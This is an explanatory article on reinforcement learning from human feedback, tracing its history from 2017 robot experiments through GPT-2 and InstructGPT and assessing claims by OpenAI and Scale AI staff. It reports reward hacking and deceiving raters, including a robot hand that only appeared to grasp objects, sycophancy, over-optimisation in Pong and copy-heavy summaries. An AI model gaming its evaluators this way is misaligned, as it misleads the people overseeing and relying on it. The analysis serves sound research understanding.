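# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how it steers generative models, and how far it depends on human judgement

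## What human feedback adds to a pretrained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare two or more outputs and pick the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict those picks, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that this could work for fairly complex tasks, using simulated robots and video games. The method became famous with ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, and companies still use it as part of turning a language model into an assistant.

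### Continuing a text and answering a request

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text from the web, books and code, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability. Modern models train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026). To generate text, a program samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

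This procedure trains a model to predict the next token of a web page, and a model can do that well without helping the person who typed a request at all. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, which the company had made by training its base model GPT-3 further on human feedback. OpenAI printed a sample of each model's response to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with more requests of the same sort, asking for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution for a six-year-old. InstructGPT wrote that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back so that everyone could see them.

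On the web, a line like that could easily appear in a list of exercises, where the most likely next line is another exercise, so GPT-3 was not malfunctioning. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that the model continues the pattern the text would follow on some random web page.

A useless continuation also does not mean that the base model lacks the knowledge. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly continued with George W. Bush, but then ran on through the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and some remarks on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model, answered with Bush's name and the dates of his two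 terms, then stopped.

Post-training is everything developers do to a base model's weights after pretraining to make the model useful and well behaved. The part that matters most for RLHF is steering, which means making the model more likely to give some of the answers it can already give and less likely to give others.

It is less settled whether post-training only steers a model or also teaches it new abilities. OpenAI leaned towards the first view in 2022, suggesting that its procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. It reasoned that training on feedback used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, too little to teach much that was new. Lambert holds a version of this view, which he calls the elicitation theory. One of his examples is OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 after its developers redid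 the post-training and left most of the pretraining alone. But he thinks the theory fits light post-training much better than the heavy reinforcement learning behind recent frontier models. Elicitation seems about right as an explanation of how a model goes from continuing a prompt to answering it.

### Why people judge instead of writing a formula

In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to get more of it. Somebody has to decide what earns the reward. In a video game, it can be the score. Nobody has a formula for how well a text explains something to a child, and the obvious substitutes work badly. Rewarding short sentences and common words, for example, would produce them whether or not they explained anything.

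*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) starts with tasks whose goals are hard to specify, such as training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. An engineer would have to define a clean table in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough definition will often reward behaviour the engineer didn't want. The robot could instead learn from demonstrations, but these require someone who can perform the task, and a person can't easily demonstrate a movement for a body with many joints and an inhuman shape. The same person can usually recognise the movement on seeing it, so the researchers asked people only to judge the behaviour they were shown.

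The best-known result in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. The robot began by moving at random. Periodically, a person saw two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A neural network called the reward predictor learned from these choices to score the robot's behaviour, so that the preferred clip in a pair usually scored higher. Meanwhile, the robot trained to increase its score, and its new attempts supplied new clips. The system trained several predictors and showed the person the pairs on which their predictions differed most.

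After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright. By then it had accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). At two clips per comparison, the rater can have watched at most an hour of that. The predictor scored the rest, which makes the method practical, since no one could watch every attempt. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand. It worked, but they thought the resulting flip was much less elegant.

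*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) includes the backflip among the things a non-expert can teach with about half an hour of feedback. But Christiano and colleagues state in their paper that they gave the backflip feedback themselves, so it isn't evidence of what non-experts can teach. The broader claim still has support, because contractors who knew nothing of the algorithm judged most of the standard robot tasks, where training on 700 comparisons came close to matching training on the true reward.

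Another experiment in the same paper may demonstrate steering better. In the racing game Enduro, players score by overtaking other cars. The researchers used about 1,300 comparisons to train a car to stay level with the others instead. They had used the same game and learning method before, but this time the people judging the clips preferred different behaviour.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" asked people for comparisons rather than scores because their comparisons were much more consistent. It still allowed for error by training the reward predictor on the assumption that one choice in ten was random.

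Human feedback also caused problems early on. In one task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters, who saw a flat image, approved. OpenAI fixed this by drawing thick lines into the scene to help raters judge depth, without changing the algorithm. The equivalent in a chatbot is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A person can also mistake this for a good answer.

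The other failure did not depend on rater mistakes. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to keep the ball going back and forth for ever without winning or losing the point. Leike and colleagues attribute this to the agent repeatedly reaching situations on which nobody had given feedback, where the predictor could overestimate the reward. Researchers call the general problem over-optimisation, where the learned score keeps rising after what people want has stopped improving.

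### From clips to answers

Moving the method to language took a few years. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), known as the InstructGPT paper, set out the three-stage recipe that later work treats as standard.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write example answers to a set of prompts and the base model learns to imitate them through the same next-token procedure as in pretraining. After this training, the model tends to respond to questions with answers.

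In the next stage, people choose between answers instead of writing them. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and a rater marks which is better. A rater is a person who compares, scores or criticises outputs, though many papers use the terms labeller or annotator. Each choice is called a preference comparison. Developers use many thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, which has the same function as the reward predictor in the backflip example. It can score any answer, including those that no rater will ever see.

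The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. The reward model is reliable only for answers somewhat like those the raters compared, so developers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model it started from.

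The usual reason for adding human feedback rather than more examples, which Wolfe gives in *The Story of RLHF*, is that making human-written text more probable is a different aim from producing good text. Imitation works token by token, and it penalises a harmless change of wording as well as a wrong date. When people compare answers, they judge each one as a whole, and, as Lambert points out, their comparisons also show the model what to avoid, which examples cannot do. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) reports that models trained on feedback wrote better summaries than models ten times their size trained only on examples. Human judges decided which summaries were better, which is reasonable for text that people will read, but it means that training and testing both relied on human judgement.

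At the end of 2026 this recipe is one part of a larger post-training process. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) names three methods: supervised fine-tuning, RLHF with its relatives, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as a correct final number or a passed software test, replaces the reward model. Most of the recent growth is outside RLHF. Lambert reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute at the start of 2024 to 55% by the end of 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. The largest runs he describes train models to carry out tasks as agents, across roughly a million practice environments. In his March talk, Lambert said that human preferences were still part of the field but changing far more slowly than the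 rest of it, and that AI models now supply much of the feedback in comparisons. Companies still pay people for such feedback. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that workers on outside platforms do to improve its models.

Developers of image and video generators tune their models on human preferences too, with raters choosing between pictures or clips.

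### Three questions in one claim

The statement that RLHF steers generative models through human judgement runs together several claims that could be true or false separately.

The moon-landing example cannot show whether human feedback steers the model, because InstructGPT had learned from written answers as well as from comparisons, and either might account for the change. Comparing the same model with and without training on the raters' choices would give better evidence. Finding the raters' particular tastes and mistakes in the finished model would also help, since those are hard to explain any other way.

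Developers can use preference comparisons without reinforcement learning. They can have a model write many answers, keep the ones that a reward model scores highest, and train on those. They can also train the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. If these methods produce much the same assistant, then most of the improvement comes from the human judgements and little from the reinforcement learning algorithm.

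The judgement doesn't have to come from human raters. Another AI model can make the comparisons, as can a model or a person working from a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading an output. For some tasks, a verifiable reward replaces comparisons altogether. People still write the rubric or choose the test that determines the reward, so these methods change whose judgement counts. That group was already narrow when human raters made all the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of their own labellers and researchers, not to any broader idea of human values.

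## What people at OpenAI and Scale AI say human feedback does

In September 2022 Long Ouyang, first author of the InstructGPT paper, explained the model at an event run by Scale AI, a company that sells human-made training data. Scale AI had recruited some of InstructGPT's labellers, so OpenAI was describing the benefits of human feedback at a supplier's event. Scale AI's notice for the talk opened with the claim that making a language model bigger doesn't by itself make it better at following a user's intent, repeated word for word from the first lines of the paper's abstract.

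In Scale's write-up of the talk, Andresen's *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (2022), Ouyang argues that people want language models to do valuable intellectual work, but base models are unfit for it because they are "trained to produce the next word". OpenAI wanted to treat the models as assistants. Aerin Kim, the Scale engineering manager who led the discussion, was impressed that a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model followed prompts better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang replied, in Andresen's paraphrase, that it could make more sense to spend money on human feedback than on computing power.

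The advice favours Scale AI, which sells training data, and the wording here is Scale AI's. Developers did later shift computing power from pretraining to other kinds of training, but by Lambert's figures most of it went to methods other than RLHF. Ouyang told the audience that InstructGPT still made things up, especially when a question rested on a false premise, that it hedged unnecessarily, and that nothing stopped it from following harmful instructions.

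Scale AI sells human feedback services, so its staff had an obvious reason to be less modest about what feedback does. The company's undated explainer of RLHF includes five notes offering its annotators, datasets or RLHF service. The explainer also reports that models trained on human feedback "consistently outperform those without", based on scores from human raters. This means people preferred the outputs of models trained on people's preferences, which is a fair test of a chatbot's appeal but a weak test of its accuracy.

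Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and then chief executive, interviewed OpenAI's president Greg Brockman in October 2022. The summary in Scale AI's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2022) credits InstructGPT with making OpenAI's models practical for rewriting a paragraph or reorganising code. In George and Wang's *Unlocking AI's Future* (2024), Wang attributes all progress in AI to compute, data and algorithms. He says Nvidia powers compute, labs such as OpenAI lead on algorithms, and "data is fueled by Scale".

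By then, Wang was using "data" to mean records of work that nobody had written down, such as a person looking something up, writing a short program, charting the result, hitting an error and going back. He wanted experts to help produce these records, and said the lack of them was the biggest obstacle to many of the abilities that developers wanted. Ouyang's raters, by contrast, had ranked answers that a model could already produce. Wang's claim is about teaching a model new abilities, so evidence about preference comparisons doesn't support it.

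### Selecting abilities and determining behaviour

In its weak form, the claim that human feedback steers a model means that feedback only selects among abilities the model already has, which is close to Lambert's elicitation theory. In its strong form, it means that feedback determines how the finished model behaves, so what raters approved of largely explains the model's habits.

Feedback could both select a model's behaviour and determine it in detail, since the selection could be very thorough. But if feedback mostly selects, a small amount should have a large effect, including in areas where nobody gave any, and other ways of selecting should work about as well. If it determines behaviour in detail, the raters' tastes and working conditions should be evident throughout the finished model's behaviour.

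Ouyang's evidence fits the weak reading. InstructGPT followed instructions in other languages, even though its training was overwhelmingly in English. It could also do some basic programming, though none of the labellers were programmers. Kim asked whether the training method explained this. Ouyang wasn't sure, but suspected that the reason was the variety of uses in the training data. Scale's explainer mentions researchers who think GPT-3 already had many of ChatGPT's abilities. It concludes that the newer models seem very well aligned with human values and understand their own scope very well, a much stronger claim that doesn't follow from preference scores.

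John Schulman gave the most detailed account of anyone at either company. He co-founded OpenAI, led the creation of ChatGPT and was running the post-training team when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in May 2024. In the interview, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, he says a base model can take on all sorts of personas. Post-training is meant to produce one of them, a helpful assistant.

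Schulman's best example comes from early versions of ChatGPT, which would claim to have sent an email or offer to call an Uber. The team wrote some examples in which the model explained that it couldn't do such things, and mixed them in with the other training data. He remembered "something like 30 examples". The model then became more accurate about many other things it couldn't do, though the examples hadn't covered them. Schulman saw the same pattern elsewhere. Training the assistant on English also made it behave sensibly in Spanish, and training on text carried over to images. A preference model trained for helpfulness, with no science or programming in its data, would still generalise to those subjects to some extent.

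Thirty examples are far too few to teach a model what email is or what software can do, but they could be enough to select which character the model adopts if it can already produce many. Schulman was speaking from memory and had no controlled comparison, but the result he described is hard to explain if feedback has to build behaviour piece by piece.

Yet Schulman sounded much closer to the strong reading when Patel asked whether RLHF gives a model a drive, a goal or an impulse. He saw some similarities to a drive, and said the model is "just trying to produce something" that people will like and think is accurate. He found this reassuring for safety, because such a model would aim only for approval of its text. He was less sure about models that use tools to carry out long sequences of actions.

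Schulman traced some of ChatGPT's habits to its raters. He said people like bullet points and long, informative answers, and the raters mostly judged one message at a time. A short reply that ends in a question looks incomplete next to one that covers every possibility, even if the short reply would have led to a better conversation. Some raters may also have pasted their tasks into a chatbot and submitted its answer, so that the "human" judgement came from another model. Schulman couldn't say how much of the style came from such quirks and how much from what people really want. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远*, he added at a panel in September 2026 that models trained with reinforcement learning keep reusing the same story themes and character names.

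Schulman therefore holds the weak reading about abilities and something near the strong reading about manner. That combination seems the most defensible, though part of what he describes results from how OpenAI set up the labellers' task. He gave another example of this from before ChatGPT, when OpenAI asked labellers to judge whether a model completed a text helpfully. Neither the labellers nor the model had a clear idea of what that meant. Once the task was a chat, people knew roughly what a helpful robot should be like, and the model's personality became much more coherent.

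Patel also asked about GPT-4, whose current version had an Elo score about 100 points above the original's. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head contests, and a 100-point gap means the newer version should win about 64% of them. Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training as a whole, including better data and repeated rounds of releasing a model and collecting more data, so the gain can't be credited to preference comparisons alone.

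### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper with the backflipping robot, wanted to make AI do what people want, rather than to make a good product. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he says he has thought since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to do this is to have people rate a system's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then train the system to take actions they rate highly.

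Christiano expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it was in a position to do serious damage. He was interested in more elaborate methods in which AI systems help the human judge, but those also learn from slow and expensive human evaluations. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought learning from such evaluations was impractical, and RLHF was meant to show that it could be done. He considered using feedback generated by a program, but his manager Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling.

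Christiano still defends the work, but he thinks people overestimate its practical effect. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, he wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" and that imitation learning "works nearly as well". A commenter objected that RLHF was about the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of investment.

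The reply to that comment compared two models that OpenAI had already released to developers, one tuned with supervised training and the next with RLHF. The difference between them was modest. The reply gave more weight to the chat format, how easily anyone could try it, and how little of the progress since GPT-3 the public had noticed. It argued that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

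The commenter's premise was also factually wrong. Schulman told Patel that ChatGPT was built on GPT-3.5, a newer base model that was already good at language and code. OpenAI also didn't expect a hit. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that the company had to pay about 200 people to test ChatGPT before its release, and that he saw the launch largely as a rehearsal for serving GPT-4. Although those testers were using the RLHF-trained model, there were only a few signs, visible on close inspection, that people would love the product.

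A conflict remains with Ouyang's talk, where Andresen reports that RLHF improved GPT-3 considerably more than training on human-written answers did. One of Schulman's remarks may resolve most of it. He thought an outsider could have got decently close to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning, but only if people had edited the model's own outputs over several rounds. He thought a single round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because even excellent human writing is hard for a model to fit. If he is right, a developer can't easily do without people responding to the model's own outputs, and the algorithm used to train on their responses matters less.

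### Training for approval

Diogo Almeida worked on InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4. As far as he can tell, "roughly 100%" of language model use involves models trained with RLHF, according to *Jev CEO* (2026), a write-up of his conference talk by the organiser, AI Engineer. He nevertheless complains that the method is an unexpected detour.

Almeida bases his argument on a distinction between assistance and automation. In assistance, a person is involved throughout, and satisfying that person is part of the task. Automation is software that runs on a server with nobody watching, and it only has to do the job dependably. He counts coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code as assistance because they still work with and answer to a user. RLHF trains a model to produce what people prefer, so in his view it naturally yields good assistants and, for the same reason, poor automation. He points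 to customer service, where companies let AI guide people through the documentation but keep human staff for any decision that could cost the company money.

He suggests that a reward model can easily detect an expression of doubt and give it a lower score, so a model that can't answer correctly scores better by sounding sure or by saying whatever is most likely to please. His example is a social media post in which somebody sent ChatGPT a recording of fart noises, presented it as their own music, and got feedback describing it as eerie and atmospheric.

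Almeida also has a product to sell. His company, TypeSafe, launched a model called Jev in September 2026, after the talk. Jev returns decisions with probabilities attached, and TypeSafe says it trains for calibration, so decisions given a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. Almeida did not present a training algorithm or reliability results in the talk.

The argument has gaps even without the sales interest. His 100% figure is evidence that RLHF is used nearly everywhere, but it doesn't measure how much of any model's behaviour comes from it, and by 2026 the leading models had also been through a great deal of reinforcement learning with automatic checks. A company might keep people in charge of refunds because it is liable for mistakes, however the model was trained. And as AI Engineer points out, InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3 did, so training on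 preferences doesn't always make a model less truthful. His point about the target does hold up. Approval differs from correctness, and a method that rewards approval will produce correct answers only as far as the judges can tell the two apart. He agrees with Ouyang and Schulman about abilities. He considers pretraining a remarkable achievement and thinks the difficulty lies in how developers draw out the abilities it gives a model.

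### Which judgements people keep

OpenAI has acknowledged for years that RLHF depends on human judges. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), it said its approach was to improve both how its systems learn from human feedback and how well they help people evaluate AI. In an exchange after his 2023 TED talk, reprinted by The Hammock Papers (2025), Brockman said that he focused a lot on "providing really high-quality feedback". A speaker at a 2024 OpenAI Forum event said that RLHF "fundamentally relies on reliable human supervision", and that if nobody can evaluate what a model is doing, it may not be clear how to train it to behave well.

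Schulman described the people who supplied that supervision in 2024 as an international group, much like the people who do odd jobs on freelance sites such as Upwork. Raters for science and technical tasks were more likely to live in India or other middle-income countries, while raters for English writing were more likely to live in the United States. He said some did the work at least as well as OpenAI's researchers, and more carefully.

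He already doubted that their choices were the only way to record what people want. He told Patel that preference models pick up subtleties that would be hard to put into a manual, but guessed that a fairly long document could capture most of them. OpenAI was about to publish such a document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and works through difficult cases.

By September 2026 Schulman was chief scientist at another AI company, Thinking Machines. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that AI research still gets held up where a model "has worse judgment" or can't check itself well enough. According to 张, he also argued that even if AI took over all the technical work, people would still have to define what they want, and that post-training teams are large because people have to decide how a model should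 behave in countless situations.

Training a model on human feedback is different from keeping people in charge of it once it is in use, though the phrase "humans in the loop" covers both. A developer could train a model entirely on raters' choices and then let it run unsupervised, or train it with automatic checks and have a person approve everything it does. Schulman told Patel in 2024 that people should oversee important decisions even in a firm that AI could run successfully on its own, and that this might require regulation if firms without people outcompeted the rest. Brockman told Stratechery that human judgement, oversight and control must be maintained "forever". But he also described a month in which OpenAI let a model optimise a chip design without reading its changes, because the company had tools to verify them. Engineers went through the changes afterwards.

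Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, has become more worried about the problem he started with. Speaking as a private citizen in a November interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he says he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligent system.

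## GPT-2, 2019: OpenAI trains on the choices of Scale AI's raters

In 2019, OpenAI took the method it had tried on simulated robots and applied it to GPT-2, the base model that came before GPT-3. It bought the human judgements from Scale AI. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the fine-tuned model matched the raters' preferences, but that those preferences did not always match the researchers' own.

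The simplest tasks concerned style. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 a few lines from a book and had it continue for about a sentence. A Scale rater saw four such continuations and picked the happiest or, in a separate project, the most vividly descriptive. Showing four at once let the rater judge several outputs after reading the passage only once. An earlier version had asked for scores from 1 to 10, but good raters used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model's writing changed.

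OpenAI trained the reward model on these choices, assuming that a rater was about 2.7 times as likely to pick a continuation as one that scored a point lower. GPT-2 then wrote 2 million practice continuations for the reward model to score. The reward model had learned from 5,000 human choices, or one for every 400 practice continuations.

OpenAI worried that a reward model trained only on the original GPT-2's writing would misjudge what GPT-2 wrote once training had changed it, much as the 2017 reward predictor had gone wrong in Pong. So during training, the current model repeatedly wrote new continuations, Scale's raters chose among them, and OpenAI's program retrained the reward model on the growing collection of choices. Scale had to return answers within about 30 minutes and supply roughly 5,000 labels an hour, according to Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019).

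### Five thousand choices for a change of style

For style, OpenAI got its main results without the live loop, using 5,000 comparisons of the original model's writing, which Scale's raters could produce in about an hour. Raters preferred the tuned model to the original 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness. Using the live loop or four times as many comparisons did not noticeably improve the results.

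In one passage, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. The original GPT-2 mostly continued the conversation, for example with a request to speak to an officer. In all three of the tuned model's continuations that Ziegler and colleagues printed, a policeman smiles at the visitors.

This is a much cleaner example of steering than the moon-landing answer. Both versions had the same earlier training, and nobody had written happy continuations for the tuned version to imitate, so the difference came from training on the raters' choices.

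The researchers also tried replacing the raters with a classifier that had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and trained GPT-2 on its scores. Raters preferred the model trained on human choices in 77% of passages. In a scene where a character called Ailia rises to her feet as calmly as she can, the classifier-trained model produced the line of dialogue "I love this whole room", which reads like a hotel review.

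The same pool of raters supplied the training data and judged the results. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous", because a model can do well by exploiting quirks in how the raters work. This mattered a great deal for summaries, but probably not much for happiness, since whether a sentence is happy depends mostly on whether people find it happy.

### Why the summariser copied

OpenAI also trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts whose authors had added a short summary, or "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). OpenAI used the live loop and collected 60,000 comparisons for its main models. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to human-written reference summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

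For a model as weak as GPT-2, that was too good to be true. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences out of the text. OpenAI counted how many sentences in each model's summaries did not appear in the source, and the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind for statements that the source did not support:

| Summaries from | New sentences, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit |
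|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained on raters' choices | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained on written summaries | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained on written summaries, then raters' choices | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Human reference summaries | 96.7% | 98.9% | not counted | not counted |

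The model at least copied selectively. It began its summary with the first three words of the article for 77.6% of news stories, but for only 1.4% of those that opened with a label such as "Winner:". The original GPT-2 also avoided such openings, so the model may not have learned this from the raters.

OpenAI offered two explanations for the copying. One was that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Raters were instructed to mark a summary down for including information that wasn't in the text, but their instructions didn't mention copying. The original GPT-2 sometimes copied, and what it copied was accurate, so the raters' choices reinforced copying.

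Raters preferred the copying model's summaries of Reddit posts to those of the model trained on both written summaries and raters' choices, by 80% to 20%. This looks like good judgement, since 26 of the copying model's 30 summaries were accurate, against 11 of the other model's. When GPT-2 paraphrased, it often swapped names or merged several sentences into a false one.

But accuracy can't explain why raters rejected the human references, which OpenAI's researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Simply copying the first three sentences of a text beat the references by even more, winning on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles, and narrowly beat the model trained on 60,000 comparisons.

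OpenAI's other explanation was that the raters were hurrying. To compare four summaries properly, a person has to read the whole article and weigh one summary's omissions against another's mistakes. It is much quicker to check whether a sentence appears in the article. OpenAI thought raters had started choosing whatever was copied, and that its own quality control had failed to catch this.

The evidence for this is indirect, and the Reddit result is weaker than it looks because some Reddit users had written their summaries as jokes. The reference summary for a long, heartfelt post about the singer Emma Blackery reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A conscientious rater could easily prefer a few copied sentences to that. The news references are harder to dismiss, yet raters chose the copying model over them 84% of the time.

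The agreement rates in the appendix to Ziegler and colleagues' paper also suggest that the raters shared a habit. When judging happiness, two raters picked the same option out of four 38% of the time, while a rater and a researcher agreed 44% of the time. We would expect this if the raters were applying the researchers' standard with some random carelessness. For Reddit summaries, two raters agreed 46% of the time, while a rater and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. Random carelessness wouldn't make raters agree more with one another than with the researchers, but a shared standard of their own would. This evidence is only suggestive, because the difference is not far outside the margins of error and some of these figures are attributed to different pairs in the paper's main text.

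### How Scale tested its raters

Scale normally had several people do or review each task, and held back finished batches until it knew more about the people who had done them. It could do neither in OpenAI's live loop, because it had to return each answer as soon as one person had given it. Scale relied instead on hidden tests, which it called benchmark tasks.

For each new project, Scale's system took a small sample of the tasks and gave each one to several of its most trusted raters. If nearly all of them picked the same option, the task became a test, with that option as the right answer. Once it had enough tests, Scale opened the project to its wider workforce and mixed the tests in with the real tasks. It blocked the work of people who did badly on the tests. At first everyone got tests at the same rate, but Scale later had the system send more to anyone whose work seemed to be slipping.

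This went smoothly until the descriptiveness project, when an audit found that quality had dropped. The average time per task was also falling. The most descriptive of the four continuations was very often the longest, so a rater could always pick the longest, pass enough of the tests, and earn far more than someone who read all four. Scale AI corrected this by adding tests in which the longest option was wrong and giving them extra weight.

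That blocked one shortcut, but Scale had to discover it first. To catch raters who always chose copied summaries, Scale would have needed tests in which the copied summary was the wrong answer. But it took the right answers from its trusted raters. If those raters also favoured copied text, choosing it would have helped others pass the tests.

Scale acknowledged another drawback of building tests from tasks on which trusted raters agree. Those tasks are the clearer ones, so the tests do not represent the whole project. Scale accepted this because it wanted to remove cheats and unqualified workers while leaving room for honest differences of taste.

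It may be hard to do better. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) consider a rater who gives a real preference between two answers with probability θ and otherwise tosses a coin. If a share *p* of attentive people would choose answer A, this rater chooses it with probability θ*p* + (1 − θ)/2. If nine in ten attentive people prefer A, a fully attentive rater will choose it 90% of the time and a coin-tosser 50%, so a modest number of such questions can tell them apart. If attentive people are evenly divided, both raters will choose A half the time, so such questions can't tell them apart, however many are asked.

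Liu and colleagues conclude that test questions should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary tasks. In their trial with people recruited through the survey platform Prolific, such questions revealed the raters' behaviour better than standard attention checks did. But doing well on them shows only that a rater pays attention when the answer is clear. OpenAI also trained on comparisons between very similar outputs, and even its own researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time.

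The tests also became easier for an observant rater to spot as training went on, because Scale had made them from the original GPT-2's writing and the model's style had since changed. Answers went straight back to OpenAI, so the reward model might already have learned from a poor rater's choices by the time Scale identified the person. OpenAI often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had finished.

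### A reversed sign

The strangest failure came from a bug in the code rather than from the raters' judgement. OpenAI introduced the bug while reorganising the code, and it reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever the reward model scored lowest.

This would normally have produced gibberish, because the reward also included the KL penalty, and reversing the whole reward turns that penalty into a bonus for moving away from the original model's writing. When Ziegler and colleagues tested GPT-2 without the penalty, it continued different passages with the same string, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly", and the sentiment classifier rated such output 99.97% positive.

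But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself. The two reversals cancelled out for the penalty, so the model still had to write fluently, while the raters' preferences remained reversed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes the output as "not gibberish but maximally bad".

In the happiness project, OpenAI had told the raters to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, and never to choose it even if it was cheerful. With the sign reversed, GPT-2 therefore soon wrote nothing but sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

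In their video script *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* (2024), Jai and Writer note that OpenAI never published the exact error, but suggest that somebody may have deleted a minus sign in a variable that the code used twice. In their account, the more firmly the raters rejected explicit text, the better the reward model learned to recognise it, and the more strongly the reversed reward encouraged GPT-2 to produce it.

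The researchers were asleep while this happened and discovered it only when training was over. They later suggested giving raters something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker stop the production line.

The accident is good evidence that the feedback steered the model. OpenAI had set out to make GPT-2 cheerful, but the same instructions to raters, with their effect reversed, made it obscene. Careful raters could not have prevented this, because the code determined what their choices would encourage.

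### OpenAI tries summaries again

OpenAI blamed its disappointing summaries mainly on poor data, which it thought the live loop had made worse. For its 2020 summarisation study, it changed both how it collected comparisons and how it worked with raters.

The researchers replaced the live loop with batches. They left the reward model unchanged while the policy trained, and collected new comparisons only between rounds. Raters no longer had to answer within half an hour, and the researchers had time to check the answers before training on them.

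OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through outside vendors and paid them by the hour, so nobody could earn more by rushing. The researchers spent a long time reading summaries themselves before explaining to the contractors what they meant by a good one. They answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room, held one-to-one video calls, and monitored how often the contractors' judgements matched their own.

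The contractors preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model to the Reddit users' own summaries 70% of the time. After an adjustment for length, raters also scored the model's summaries of news articles above the human references, although all its human feedback concerned Reddit posts. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports a reproduction of how the study's results changed with model size and describes more than 20 details of the implementation.

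It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from treating the raters differently, because the new models were also larger than GPT-2 and learned from written summaries before comparisons. In 2019, starting with written summaries had already reduced copying of whole sentences from 71% to 6% on Reddit posts and from 98% to 30% on news.

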